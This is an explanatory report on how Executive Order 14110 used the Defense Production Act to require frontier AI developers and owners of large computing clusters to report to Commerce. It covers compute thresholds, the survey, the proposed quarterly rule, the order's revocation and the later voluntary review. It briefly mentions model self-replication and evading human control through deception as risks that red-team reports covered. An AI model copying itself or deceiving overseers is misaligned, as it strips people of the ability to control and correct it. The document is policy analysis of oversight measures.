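# How Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act to require reports from frontier AI developers

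## What did the order require, and what law did it rest on?

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a directive on artificial intelligence, on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2(a) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring two kinds of report to the federal government. Companies developing the most powerful AI models had to describe that work, how they protected it and the results of their safety tests. Anyone who owned or was building a very large computing cluster had to disclose its location and computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that ran the scheme, sent companies a mandatory questionnaire on January 26, 2024. President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

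The requirement applied to "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for large, general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. To train such a model, computers process a large amount of data and adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs become useful. Those numbers are the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. The requirement also referred to red-teaming, which is structured testing to find a system's flaws and dangerous abilities.

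The reporting requirement takes up less than one of the 36 pages that *Executive Order 14110* (2023) fills in the Federal Register. A president can direct executive departments by executive order, but needs a statute to compel private companies. Congress had passed no AI law that required reports like these, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, passed during the Korean War.

### The Defense Production Act and section 705

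The Act lets the president direct, support and question private industry for the national defense. It originally had seven titles. According to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress let four expire in 1953: the powers to requisition property, cap prices and wages, settle labor disputes, and control consumer and real estate loans. Congress repealed those four in 2009, according to notes in the U.S. Code (2023). Titles I, III and VII remain.

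Title I lets the president compel a company to accept a contract that serves the national defense and perform it ahead of its other work. He can also allocate materials, services and facilities. Before controlling how a material is distributed across the civilian market, however, the government must find that the material is scarce and essential to the national defense. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026) sets out this condition in adopting rules for energy. Title III provides loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies meant to expand production. The first Trump administration and the Biden administration used both titles during the COVID-19 pandemic to prioritize vaccine-related contracts and finance makers of medical supplies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

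Title VII holds the general provisions: definitions, voluntary agreements with industry, a reserve of executives whom the government can call up in an emergency, and the power to investigate. The AI reports depended on that last power, which is in section 705. Section 4.2(a) of the order cites only the Act as a whole, but BIS cited section 705 when it explained its authority in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024).

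Section 705 of the Defense Production Act gives the president broad power to gather information. He may obtain information from "any person", require reports and record-keeping, inspect books, premises and property, and take sworn testimony. He may do this "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", so he can use a questionnaire. The main limit is that he must judge the information "necessary or appropriate" for enforcing or administering the Act, though the statute leaves that judgment to his discretion. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that the power covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defense, and BIS relies on that authority to conduct its surveys.

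Congress required the president to issue regulations ensuring that the power is used only after a competent authority has defined the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and only if no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate and authoritative data. Neither condition requires a declared emergency, a judge's approval or suspicion of wrongdoing.

Section 705(d) covers confidentiality. If the president deems information confidential, or the company that supplied it asks for confidential treatment, officials may not publish or disclose it unless the president determines that withholding it would be "contrary to the interest of the national defense". This protection mattered to an AI developer because its answers might describe an unannounced model or weak points in the company's security.

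A person who willfully refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Anyone who willfully breaks the confidentiality rule faces the same maximum penalty. If someone defies a subpoena, the government can also ask a federal district court to order compliance, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt. A $10,000 fine is trivial to a company that can afford to train a frontier model, so the prospect of prison or contempt is probably the main deterrent.

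### From the president to BIS

The statute gives all of this authority to the president. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13603* (2012) divides the Act's powers among the departments. Section 104(d)(2) of that order assigns the Secretary of Commerce to perform industry analyses "to assess capabilities of the industrial base to support the national ...". Section 802(a) delegates the president's Title VII powers, with some exceptions, to the head of each agency for carrying out its tasks under the Act, and section 802(b) lets those officials delegate further. Commerce then delegated the power to BIS. Executive Order 14110 could therefore rely on an existing office and existing regulations to cover a new industry.

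The chain of authority has a possible gap over subpoenas. Section 802(b)'s provision on subpoenas lists the parts of the 2012 order on priorities, production incentives and trade offsets, along with some Treasury functions, but omits the part that covers industry analyses. The list need not be exhaustive, because it follows the words "shall include", and BIS's regulations provide for subpoenas against companies that ignore a survey.

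Under those regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reproduces on its *Industrial Base Surveys* page, the agency ordinarily uses section 705 to conduct industrial base surveys. These are mandatory questionnaires that BIS sends to companies in a sector that matters to defense. A cover letter explains the purpose, and an authorized company official must certify that the answers are complete and correct. Typical sections cover facilities, products, suppliers, customers, workforce, finances, sales, and research and development. A Department of Commerce notice also lists competitive outlook and export controls among the usual topics. In November 2026, for example, Newsroom America's *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026) reported a section 705 survey of roughly 500 manufacturing entities, meant to find out why qualifying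 3D-printed parts for military use costs so much and takes so long.

A company that receives a request from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cannot withhold information because of a non-disclosure agreement with a customer, since the statutory duty to respond overrides private contracts. It also cannot send aggregate figures where BIS has asked for specific ones. BIS may excuse a recipient that has no physical presence in the United States, has no connection with the technology in question or has been in business for less than a year. It may also grant extra time, generally no more than two weeks. BIS treats every response as confidential, whether or not the company asks, and tells recipients that individual answers will not affect their eligibility for government funding.

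An ordinary survey gives officials a snapshot of a whole sector, often several hundred firms, so that they can see shortages and dependencies. Section 4.2(a) instead required a handful of developers to report "on an ongoing basis" about particular models and what they could do.

### What section 4.2(a) asked for

The provision had two parts. The first, 4.2(a)(i), covered companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models and listed three items to report.

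Item (A) required companies to report "any ongoing or planned activities" in training, developing or producing such models. Because this included plans, the government could learn of a model before the company started to train it. Companies also had to describe the physical and cybersecurity protections around the training process. The concern was that an intruder could alter the training data or code and so change how the finished model behaves, perhaps without anyone noticing.

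Item (B) required companies to report who owned the model weights, who possessed them, and what physical and digital security protected them. It did not require them to hand over the weights. One company can own the weights while another possesses them, as when a developer keeps its weights on another firm's servers. Security matters because a thief who copies the weights gets the model without paying to train it and can try to remove its safeguards.

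Item (C) concerned red-teaming. Companies had to report how their models performed in red-team tests based on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, and to describe what they had done to meet safety objectives. But Biden had given NIST 270 days to write its guidance and Commerce only 90 days to begin collecting reports. To fill the gap, the order named four subjects. Until the guidance existed, companies had to include the results of any red-teaming they had conducted on:

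- whether the model lowered the barrier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons;
- whether it could discover software vulnerabilities and develop exploits, meaning code that takes advantage of them;
- whether it could use software or tools "to influence real or virtual events";
- whether it could replicate or propagate itself.

They also had to describe any related safety measures. The first two subjects are familiar kinds of misuse, in which a person uses a model to do harm. Self-replication is a different concern, in which a model copies itself to other machines and becomes hard to shut down. The third subject is the vaguest, because the order does not define it and it could cover anything from a propaganda campaign to a model operating industrial equipment.

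The second branch, 4.2(a)(ii), covered hardware and applied to "individuals, or other organizations or entities" as well as companies. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster had to report that fact, the cluster's location and its total computing power. A university or a data-center landlord could fall under this branch without training a model. The text did not require owners to report who used their machines or for what.

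Both reporting requirements used the word "potential," which Commerce was to define by setting technical conditions. Until it did, the order's own numerical thresholds, expressed in computing operations, determined which models and clusters were covered.

When BIS summarized section 4.2(a)(i) in its 2024 proposal in the Federal Register, it listed the three items and added a fourth that does not appear in the order. The fourth item covered other information about the safety and reliability of models, or about activities or risks that raise national security concerns. Such a catch-all would give officials much more freedom to ask follow-up questions than items (A) to (C) do.

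### Disclosure without a licence

Section 4.2(a) required developers only to disclose information. They did not need a licence to train a model or approval to release one, and although they had to report planned training, they could start without waiting for a reply. The provision gave BIS no power to halt a training run or order a developer to fix a model. A company could have reported that its model gave real help with biological weapons and released the model the next morning without breaching section 4.2(a), though other laws might still have applied.

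The provision also set no minimum standard for security. A company had to describe how it protected its model weights, but a truthful account of poor protection would have satisfied the requirement.

Item (C) required developers to report test results but did not instruct them to run tests. Its wording leaves this slightly unclear, because it refers to results in "relevant AI red-team testing" based on NIST guidance, as though every developer would be doing such testing. The interim language is clearer, since it covers testing "that the company has conducted". A developer that had never tested its model for self-replication therefore had no result to submit. This created an awkward incentive, because a company had more to disclose the harder it looked for dangers, and could truthfully report nothing if it did not look.

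BIS explained in the Federal Register that the companies' answers would help officials judge whether to stimulate development of certain models, whether defense suppliers could rely on them, and whether to invest in countermeasures against dangerous capabilities. Section 705 lets the government collect information for such decisions but doesn't give it the power to carry them out. To spend money on production, for instance, the government would have had to use Title III or another law.

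### The separate rules for cloud providers

Sections 4.2(c) and (d) of the order also involve large training runs and reports to Commerce, so they are easy to confuse with the reporting requirement. They rested on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate certain dealings with foreign parties after declaring a national emergency over a threat from abroad. Biden invoked an emergency that President Barack Obama had declared in 2015 over malicious cyber activity.

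Section 4.2(c) required Commerce to propose regulations for American companies that rent out computing power over the internet. Such a provider would have to report to Commerce when a foreign person used its service to train a large AI model that could assist in malicious cyber activity. It would also have to cut off any foreign reseller that failed to pass on the same information about its own customers. Under Section 4.2(d), American providers would have to make sure that their foreign resellers verified who was opening an account and kept records such as the customer's name, address, means of payment and internet addresses.

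Under section 4.2(a), developers reported on themselves, whereas the cloud rules under section 4.2(c) would have providers report on their foreign customers. Biden told Commerce to "require" the developers' reports within 90 days, which BIS could do at once by sending out a survey under its existing regulations. For the cloud rules, he asked only for proposed regulations, which aren't binding until an agency makes them final.

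## Which AI models and computing clusters had to be reported?

Section 3(k) of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, defined a dual-use foundation model mainly by what it could do. A model had to meet five conditions:

- its developer trained it on broad data;
- it generally uses self-supervision, which means learning by predicting parts of the data, such as the next word, without human labels;
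- it has at least tens of billions of parameters, another name for model weights;
- it is useful across a wide range of contexts;
- it performs very well, or "could be easily modified" to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically across many targets; and evading human control through deception. Safeguards did not exempt a model from the definition. A chatbot that refused every question about nerve agents could still qualify, because refusals do not remove the underlying capability.

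The first four conditions are fairly easy to check. The fifth is much harder, because a developer cannot be sure what a model will be able to do before training it, and companies could disagree in good faith about what counts as a serious risk. Section 4.2(b) avoided the problem by using numbers. Before setting new technical conditions, the Secretary of Commerce had to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and then had to update the conditions regularly. The order's interim thresholds covered:

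- any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (arithmetic on whole numbers or on numbers with a fractional part);
- any model trained with more than 10^23 operations, if the training data were primarily biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins;
- any cluster of machines in a single datacenter, networked at over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

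The first two figures measure training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model. The third measures computing capacity, the number of operations a cluster can perform per second.

Section 4.2(b) covered "any model" trained with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not anyone thought it dangerous. The biological threshold also covered models that would not meet the definition of a dual-use foundation model in section 3(k), since a specialized protein model may be small and have only one use. The order doesn't reconcile the two provisions. The most natural reading is that the numerical thresholds determined who had to report, and the definition only indicated the government's reason for requiring reports.

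### How much computing the thresholds represent

Engineers estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) and then by six. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to correct the parameter. A model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion tokens therefore needs

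6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) = 9.9 × 10^25 operations,

which is just under the threshold. For comparison, Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

A cluster at the reporting threshold could train a reportable model in roughly a month. Running at its theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, it would take 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real clusters fall well short of their maximum because chips spend time waiting for data. At 40% of the maximum, the same run takes about 29 days. A cluster half that size could do it in about two months without being reportable itself, although the developer would still have had to report the model.

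Converting 10^20 into a number of chips is less straightforward. The specification for NVIDIA's *H100 Tensor Core GPU*, a leading AI chip when Biden signed the order, lists 1,979 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 3,958 trillion with 8-bit numbers. Using fewer bits makes each number less precise, but lets the chip do more calculations per second. Both figures also assume sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page notes that the values without sparsity are half as large. Dividing 10^20 by each of the four speeds gives the number of H100s in a threshold cluster:

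| Number format | With sparsity | Without sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | about 50,500 | about 101,000 |
| 8-bit | about 25,300 | about 50,500 |

The order did not say which of a chip's speed figures to use. Without sparsity, a cluster of 60,000 H100s reaches about 5.9 × 10^19 operations per second at 16-bit precision, which is below the 10^20 threshold. At 8-bit precision it reaches about 1.2 × 10^20, and the owner would have had to report it. The words "theoretical maximum" support using the faster 8-bit figure, while "for training AI" supports leaving out sparsity, which developers seldom use in training. On that reading, about 50,500 H100s would reach the threshold, but an owner could have defended a different reading.

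Numerical precision matters less for the model threshold, because the order counted 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally. Switching to 8-bit numbers lets a developer finish training sooner without changing the total number of operations.

Either way, a cluster that met the threshold was enormous in 2023. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of that year at the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s, or roughly one threshold cluster at 16-bit precision without sparsity. It puts the fleet at 1.7 million by the end of 2025. A dashboard that Epoch AI (2026) updated in November puts the largest known AI data center at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. At 40% of its 16-bit maximum, that data center could perform 10^26 operations in about two days.

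### The changes BIS proposed

In its September 2024 proposal in the Federal Register, BIS kept the figures of 10^26 and 10^20 but changed or clarified much of what surrounded them:

| | The order's interim thresholds | The proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Network speed | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Location of cluster | One datacenter | No such condition |
| Sparsity | Not addressed | Excluded |
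| A multiplication plus an addition | Not addressed | Two operations |
| Fine-tuning | Not addressed | Included in "training" |
| Biological models | Over 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |

The proposed rule's higher network speed threshold would have excluded some slower clusters, though probably few built for frontier training, where 400 Gbit/s links were already common. Dropping the single-datacenter condition would have brought more clusters under the rule. Under the order, a company could put 6 × 10^19 operations per second of computing capacity in each of two datacenters, link them and report neither. The proposed rule would have treated the pair as one cluster if the connection was fast enough, but it still referred to "data center networking", which leaves some doubt about whether long-distance links between sites would have counted.

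The rule on counting operations could change a total by a factor of two. Chips commonly multiply two numbers and add a third in a single step. The formula above counts that step as two operations, as NVIDIA's specification does. If a company counted it as one, the 500-billion-parameter model would come to about 5 × 10^25 operations, and a cluster would need twice as many chips to reach the threshold. BIS settled this by adopting the industry convention. It also excluded sparsity, which ruled out the left-hand column of the table of chip counts. It did not specify a precision, so a threshold cluster could still mean either 50,500 or 101,000 H100s.

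BIS's proposal set the reporting threshold at a "training run" of more than 10^26 operations, but did not say whether to combine the main run with fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model afterward. It defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings guide the model. If a developer spent 8 × 10^25 operations on the main run and 4 × 10^25 on fine-tuning, neither stage would cross the threshold alone, but the total would be 1.2 × 10^26.

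### Who crossed the thresholds

When BIS published the proposal, it estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and described them all as well-resourced technology companies. It also said that the model threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use", citing Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models*, in which the largest models were OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 operations and training Gemini Ultra took 5.0 × 10^25, which is half the threshold.

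Section 4.2(a) covered planned models, but section 4.2(b) somewhat awkwardly described a model that "was trained" above the threshold. Read together, they still applied to a company planning a training run of that size, even if every model it had released was smaller. The proposed rule resolved this mismatch by expressly covering training runs planned for the next six months.

The difference between finished and planned models mattered. Epoch AI estimates that the first model to pass 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025 (*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, 2025). Trump had revoked the order a month earlier, so no publicly known general-purpose model had crossed the threshold and been released while it was in force. Yet xAI must have planned Grok-3, and almost certainly did much of its training, during that time.

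At least one finished model exceeded the biological threshold. In June 2024 the company EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, a protein-design model, and reported training its largest version with about 1.07 × 10^24 operations, more than ten times the threshold of 10^23. ESM3 also learned from the structures and functions of proteins, so the company might have disputed whether its data were "primarily" sequences. Without the lower threshold, the order would have covered no known biological model, because as of mid-2025 Epoch AI had found none above even 10^25 operations.

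Since then the general threshold has become much easier to reach. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has two models above it, Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, though Epoch AI calls the second figure speculative and gives a likely range starting at 5 × 10^25. A later Epoch AI summary names xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest known training run. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a May memo for the think tank Third Way, says that only "a handful" of models were believed to have passed 10^26, but it relies on Epoch AI's 2025 figures.

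The true number is very probably higher. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. In May 2025, its median projection was that around 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Epoch AI counted a base model and its fine-tuned variants as one model, and left out models that companies never announce.

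Outsiders also have less information than before, because frontier labs are disclosing less, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). When a company does not publish a model's parameter count, data or hardware, Epoch AI sometimes infers training compute from test scores. When Epoch AI checked this method against known cases, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. It estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used 6.4 × 10^25 operations, so an error of that size could put the model above the threshold. Developers occasionally disclose whether a model reached the threshold. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) posted a statement that Anthropic had said its Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model.

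Only rough calculations of training compute are available for the newest models. *My picture of the present in AI* assumes about 200,000 H100s running at 8-bit precision for three months at 40% of their maximum. It arrives at 1.3 × 10^27 operations, which it treats as plausible for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a similar guess by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt but found no reliable estimates for recent models. Reports under section 4.2(a) would have given the government the figures directly.

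### Compute as a trigger

Training compute is useful as a threshold mainly because a company can calculate it before training begins. A developer must choose the size of the model, the amount of data and the number of chips in advance, but can test for dangerous abilities only once the model exists. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends compute thresholds as an objective measure that allows early intervention. Such thresholds also exempt most of the industry. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and do so only once or twice a year.

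Training compute is also related to ability, at least over large differences in scale. Epoch AI finds that models trained with more compute tend to score better on benchmarks. The relationship is much weaker among models near the frontier. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 was pretrained on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

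It is even harder to infer a model's danger from a count of operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the researcher Sara Hooker's argument that the link between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", so fixed thresholds are likely to fail. Each year, better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. A developer can also train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, or fine-tune an existing model, typically with less than 1% of the original training compute.

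Another problem is that the order's threshold ignored computation used after training. A model can produce better answers if it reasons at greater length, or generates many answers and selects the best, but this doesn't count towards its training compute. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 if the developer devotes enough computation to running the model. These figures are illustrative and do not come from an experiment. Ansari still regards training compute as useful for a first screening.

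Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, raised a related objection in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, warning that compute thresholds may miss high-performing models and could burden open-source projects. The first concern is more serious because neither the order's interim thresholds nor the proposed rule let officials single out a dangerous model below 10^26, though the Secretary could have changed the technical conditions for everyone. The burden on open-source work was small in 2024, when even Llama 3.1, one of the largest models with downloadable weights, fell well below the threshold, but it would grow as training at that scale became cheaper.

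How much these weaknesses matter depends on what companies above the threshold had to do. Section 4.2(a) required them to answer questions, so wrongly including a harmless model created some paperwork. Missing a dangerous one was worse, because the government might never learn of it. Raising the threshold to keep the number of reports manageable would make missing a dangerous model more likely. Leaving it at 10^26 operations would cover more than 200 models by 2030, according to Epoch AI's median projection.

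After the order was revoked, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act adopted the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Both laws require developers to publish risk assessments and report safety incidents. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25. As Sexton notes, European regulators can also designate a model below that threshold because of its capabilities, a power that the two state laws do not expressly provide.

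## How did the Commerce Department carry out the requirement, and how did it end?

Commerce had until Sunday, January 28, 2024, to start requiring reports. BIS sent out its mandatory questionnaire, the 2024 survey, on Friday, January 26. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described the plan that day at a Hoover Institution event. The following Monday, the White House announced that agencies had completed every action due within 90 days. It said Commerce had used the Act to compel developers of the most powerful systems to report safety test results and other vital information, and that these companies also had to report large computing clusters.

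Some accounts of Raimondo's remarks made the requirement sound much broader than it was. The Internet Patrol, a blog, paraphrased her as saying that companies would have to disclose every new large language model they trained. The order required reports on language models only if their training used more than 10^26 operations, and many companies and universities train language models with a tiny fraction of that. It also covered other kinds of models above its thresholds, which the paraphrase left out.

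Akin's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), a law firm's summary of the same remarks, is closer to the order and refers to models trained with a significant amount of computing power. But it says companies had to report who owned their training data, whereas the order required them to report who owned the model weights. Raimondo may have added to the confusion by discussing two programs at once. According to the Washington Examiner's *Raimondo considers cloud reporting rules for foreign AI developers*, she said Commerce was also starting to require cloud companies to report whenever a foreign customer trained a large language model, which was the separate plan under section 4.2(c).

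### The 2024 survey

BIS published neither the questions nor a list of recipients. It later wrote in the Federal Register that it had surveyed companies "identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models". That description leaves out owners of computing clusters who did not develop models. Section 4.2(a)(ii) also covered these owners, but there is no public sign that BIS surveyed them.

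At least some recipients answered the survey. The proposed rule of September 2024 refers to "companies that completed the survey" and would have excused them from reporting the same information twice. BIS has not said how many companies responded, what they disclosed or whether any refused, and it has announced no subpoena or prosecution over the survey.

The best clues to the survey's questions come from *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), a comment on the proposed rule by the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), which represents nearly 400 companies. SIIA asked BIS to keep updating the survey's list of benchmarks for general performance and its questions about tests for dangerous capabilities. It also asked BIS to focus less on the idea of a "pause" in development or deployment, and to recognize that outside evaluators can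 seldom decide whether a company should deploy a model. These requests suggest that BIS had asked companies when they would pause work on a model and how much say outside evaluators had. Such questions concern how a company makes decisions, but the order's phrase about measures "to meet safety objectives" is probably broad enough to include them.

Outsiders could verify only part of the government's account. Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) compared the White House's claims with the evidence public by February 8. Of the 21 requirements due within 90 days, the researchers confirmed 11 as fully implemented and eight as in progress, and could not verify the other two. They rated the reporting requirement "in progress", noting that Commerce had not revealed details of its dealings with companies or the information it received. Stanford HAI also used that rating for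 requirements that called for continuing action, so it does not mean that Commerce missed its deadline.

Congress learned little more in public. Representative Jay Obernolte questioned Raimondo at a budget hearing in June 2024, but the exchange quoted in Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024) was about her legal authority, not what companies had reported. A month later, Thea Kendler, the Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration, told the Senate Banking Committee that the Act let BIS send industry "highly confidential and bespoke surveys", which informed its use of export controls and other national security policy, according to the committee's transcript, *Advancing National Security Through Export Controls* (2026). Her remark suggests that BIS could use survey answers for more than assessing an industry's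 health. She did not mention the AI survey in her opening remarks, and no senator asked about it.

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a free-market advocacy group, sued Commerce and NIST on January 10, 2024 under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to request government records. The group had requested records about the order in November and had received no response in nearly two months, according to a press release from Americans for Prosperity (2024). No records from the suit appear to have become public.

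### The plan for quarterly reports

The order called for reports "on an ongoing basis", which a single questionnaire could not supply. If a company returned its survey in February 2024 and decided in April to train a much larger model, its answers would not have mentioned that model. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its proposed rule on September 9 to create a standing obligation to report. Its press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), calls the January questionnaire a "pilot survey", though answering it had been mandatory.

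The proposed procedure had five steps:

1. A company emails BIS by the next quarterly date (January 15, April 15, July 15 or October 15) if it is carrying out a training run above the threshold or acquiring a large-scale computing cluster, or plans to do so within six months.
2. BIS sends detailed questions, and the company has 30 calendar days to answer.
3. If the notice or the answers are incomplete, BIS tells the company, which has 14 days to correct them. BIS can repeat this step until it is satisfied.
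4. If BIS wants an answer clarified, the company has seven days to respond but can ask for longer.
5. Once the company has no such activity to report, it must confirm this in each of the next seven quarters. It can then stop writing to BIS until it has something new to report.

Suppose the rule had been in force in 2025 and a company decided in May to start a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations in September. The April date has passed, so the company must notify BIS by July 15, and its notice must cover everything it plans up to January 15, 2026. If BIS sends questions on July 25, the answers are due on August 24. If BIS reports on September 2 that an answer is incomplete, the company has until September 16 to correct it. The company may already have started training by then, because it does not need BIS's approval.

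If the run ends in December and the company plans no others, its last notice of activity is due on January 15, 2026. It then sends seven statements of no activity, from April 15, 2026, to October 15, 2027.

Because the reporting dates were fixed, a company could finish a run before it had to report it. If the company instead decided on the same run on July 20, it would not have to tell BIS until October 15. A cluster just above the reporting threshold, working at 40% of its maximum, could complete 2 × 10^26 operations in about 58 days. A run that began on August 1 would therefore end in late September, before the report was due. Few companies would have organized so large a run at such short notice in 2024, but the gap would matter more as computing capacity grew.

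The obligation applied to any "covered U.S. person". BIS defined the term as a U.S. citizen or lawful permanent resident, an organization formed under U.S. law (including its foreign branches), or any individual located in the United States. Nonprofits, universities and research centers could qualify, but a foreign company training a model abroad generally would not, however powerful the model was.

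BIS estimated that all the reports together would take 5,000 hours a year. SIIA divided that figure by 15, the largest number of companies BIS expected to cover, and got about 333 hours per company for four quarterly reports. If only five companies had to report, the same total would come to 1,000 hours each. SIIA said its members' experience suggested a considerably heavier burden but offered no estimate of its own. Even ten times 333 hours would be less than two full-time employees' work for a year, which is a small burden for a company training frontier models.

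### Objections to the proposal

BIS accepted comments until October 11, 2024 and asked specifically about the quarterly schedule and how to collect and store the data. SIIA wanted reports once or twice a year to reduce the time companies spent on paperwork, but this would have lengthened the gaps between reports. With one report a year and a six-month planning window, a company could have planned, trained and released a model without notifying BIS beforehand. BIS could have prevented some of this by requiring companies to report plans further ahead, but longer-range plans are less reliable.

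SIIA had a stronger argument about security. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive", yet it proposed to receive the quarterly notices by email. SIIA warned against encrypting an attachment and then emailing the password separately, since an intruder in the inbox would have both. It suggested a secure portal, with the data isolated from other systems and tight limits on who could see it. The proposed rule required email only for the notices and the statements of no activity, and let BIS specify how companies should send their detailed answers. Still, a notice alone could reveal an unannounced training run to a rival or a foreign government. Kendler had told senators in July that BIS needed roughly $100 million to modernize "antiquated" information technology, though she was speaking about the whole agency.

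SIIA also asked whether BIS would exempt the reports from FOIA requests. BIS had promised to treat them as confidential under section 705(d), but its proposal did not mention FOIA. SIIA was also concerned that BIS would collect more data than it could use, and recommended limiting the questions to what national defense required while giving companies more room to explain their answers.

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) wanted BIS to withdraw the rule. It disputed the legal authority for the rule and argued that the rule would put proprietary information at risk and subject developers to "ongoing and indefinite" reporting. The foundation was right that reporting would have been indefinite for active frontier developers, who would have had to report for as long as they kept training models above the threshold. A company that left the field could have stopped after seven quarters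 without activity.

### Revocation

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148. Americans for Prosperity's *AI Action Plan Comments* (2025) praised the decision and noted that he had also revoked dozens of Biden's other executive actions at the same time. Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which told his advisers to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy of strengthening American dominance in AI. The review's conclusions about the survey and the proposed rule do not appear to be public.

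BIS did not finish the rule in the about three months between the close of comments and the revocation. It does not appear to have issued a final version since, or to have formally withdrawn the proposal. The revocation removed the instruction the rule was meant to carry out, so quarterly reporting never began.

Mandatory reporting therefore lasted 360 days from the date of the survey and produced one known round of answers. This makes it uncertain whether the government received advance notice of xAI's Grok-3, the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10^26 operations. If xAI settled its plans after answering the survey, or never received one, BIS might not have received a report on the model unless it asked again.

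BIS has not said whether it kept, used or destroyed the answers. Section 705(d) still protects their confidentiality, because it is part of the Act and does not depend on Biden's order.

### Voluntary access under Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which again addressed what the government should know about frontier models but asked companies to cooperate voluntarily. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that developers may give the government 30 days to examine a new model before they release it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Agencies decide which models to cover through a classified benchmarking process that measures models' cyber capabilities, whereas Biden's order used training compute.

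The newer arrangement can let officials examine a model much more closely, because they can run their own tests instead of depending on whatever tests a company had run, as they did under section 4.2(a). But they get access near the end of development, whereas section 4.2(a) covered training that a company was still planning. The review concentrates on cyber capabilities, while Biden's order also covered biological weapons and self-replication.

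The main difference is that the review is voluntary, while a company that ignored the 2024 survey risked prosecution. The Congressional Research Service warns that the voluntary approach could leave gaps if major developers refuse to take part, agencies define the covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to identify the risks.

Although cooperation is voluntary, developers may find it hard to refuse. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce used export controls, a separate legal power, to make Anthropic suspend access to its two most advanced models. It lifted the controls on June 30. Developers who saw this have a reason to cooperate even where no law requires it.

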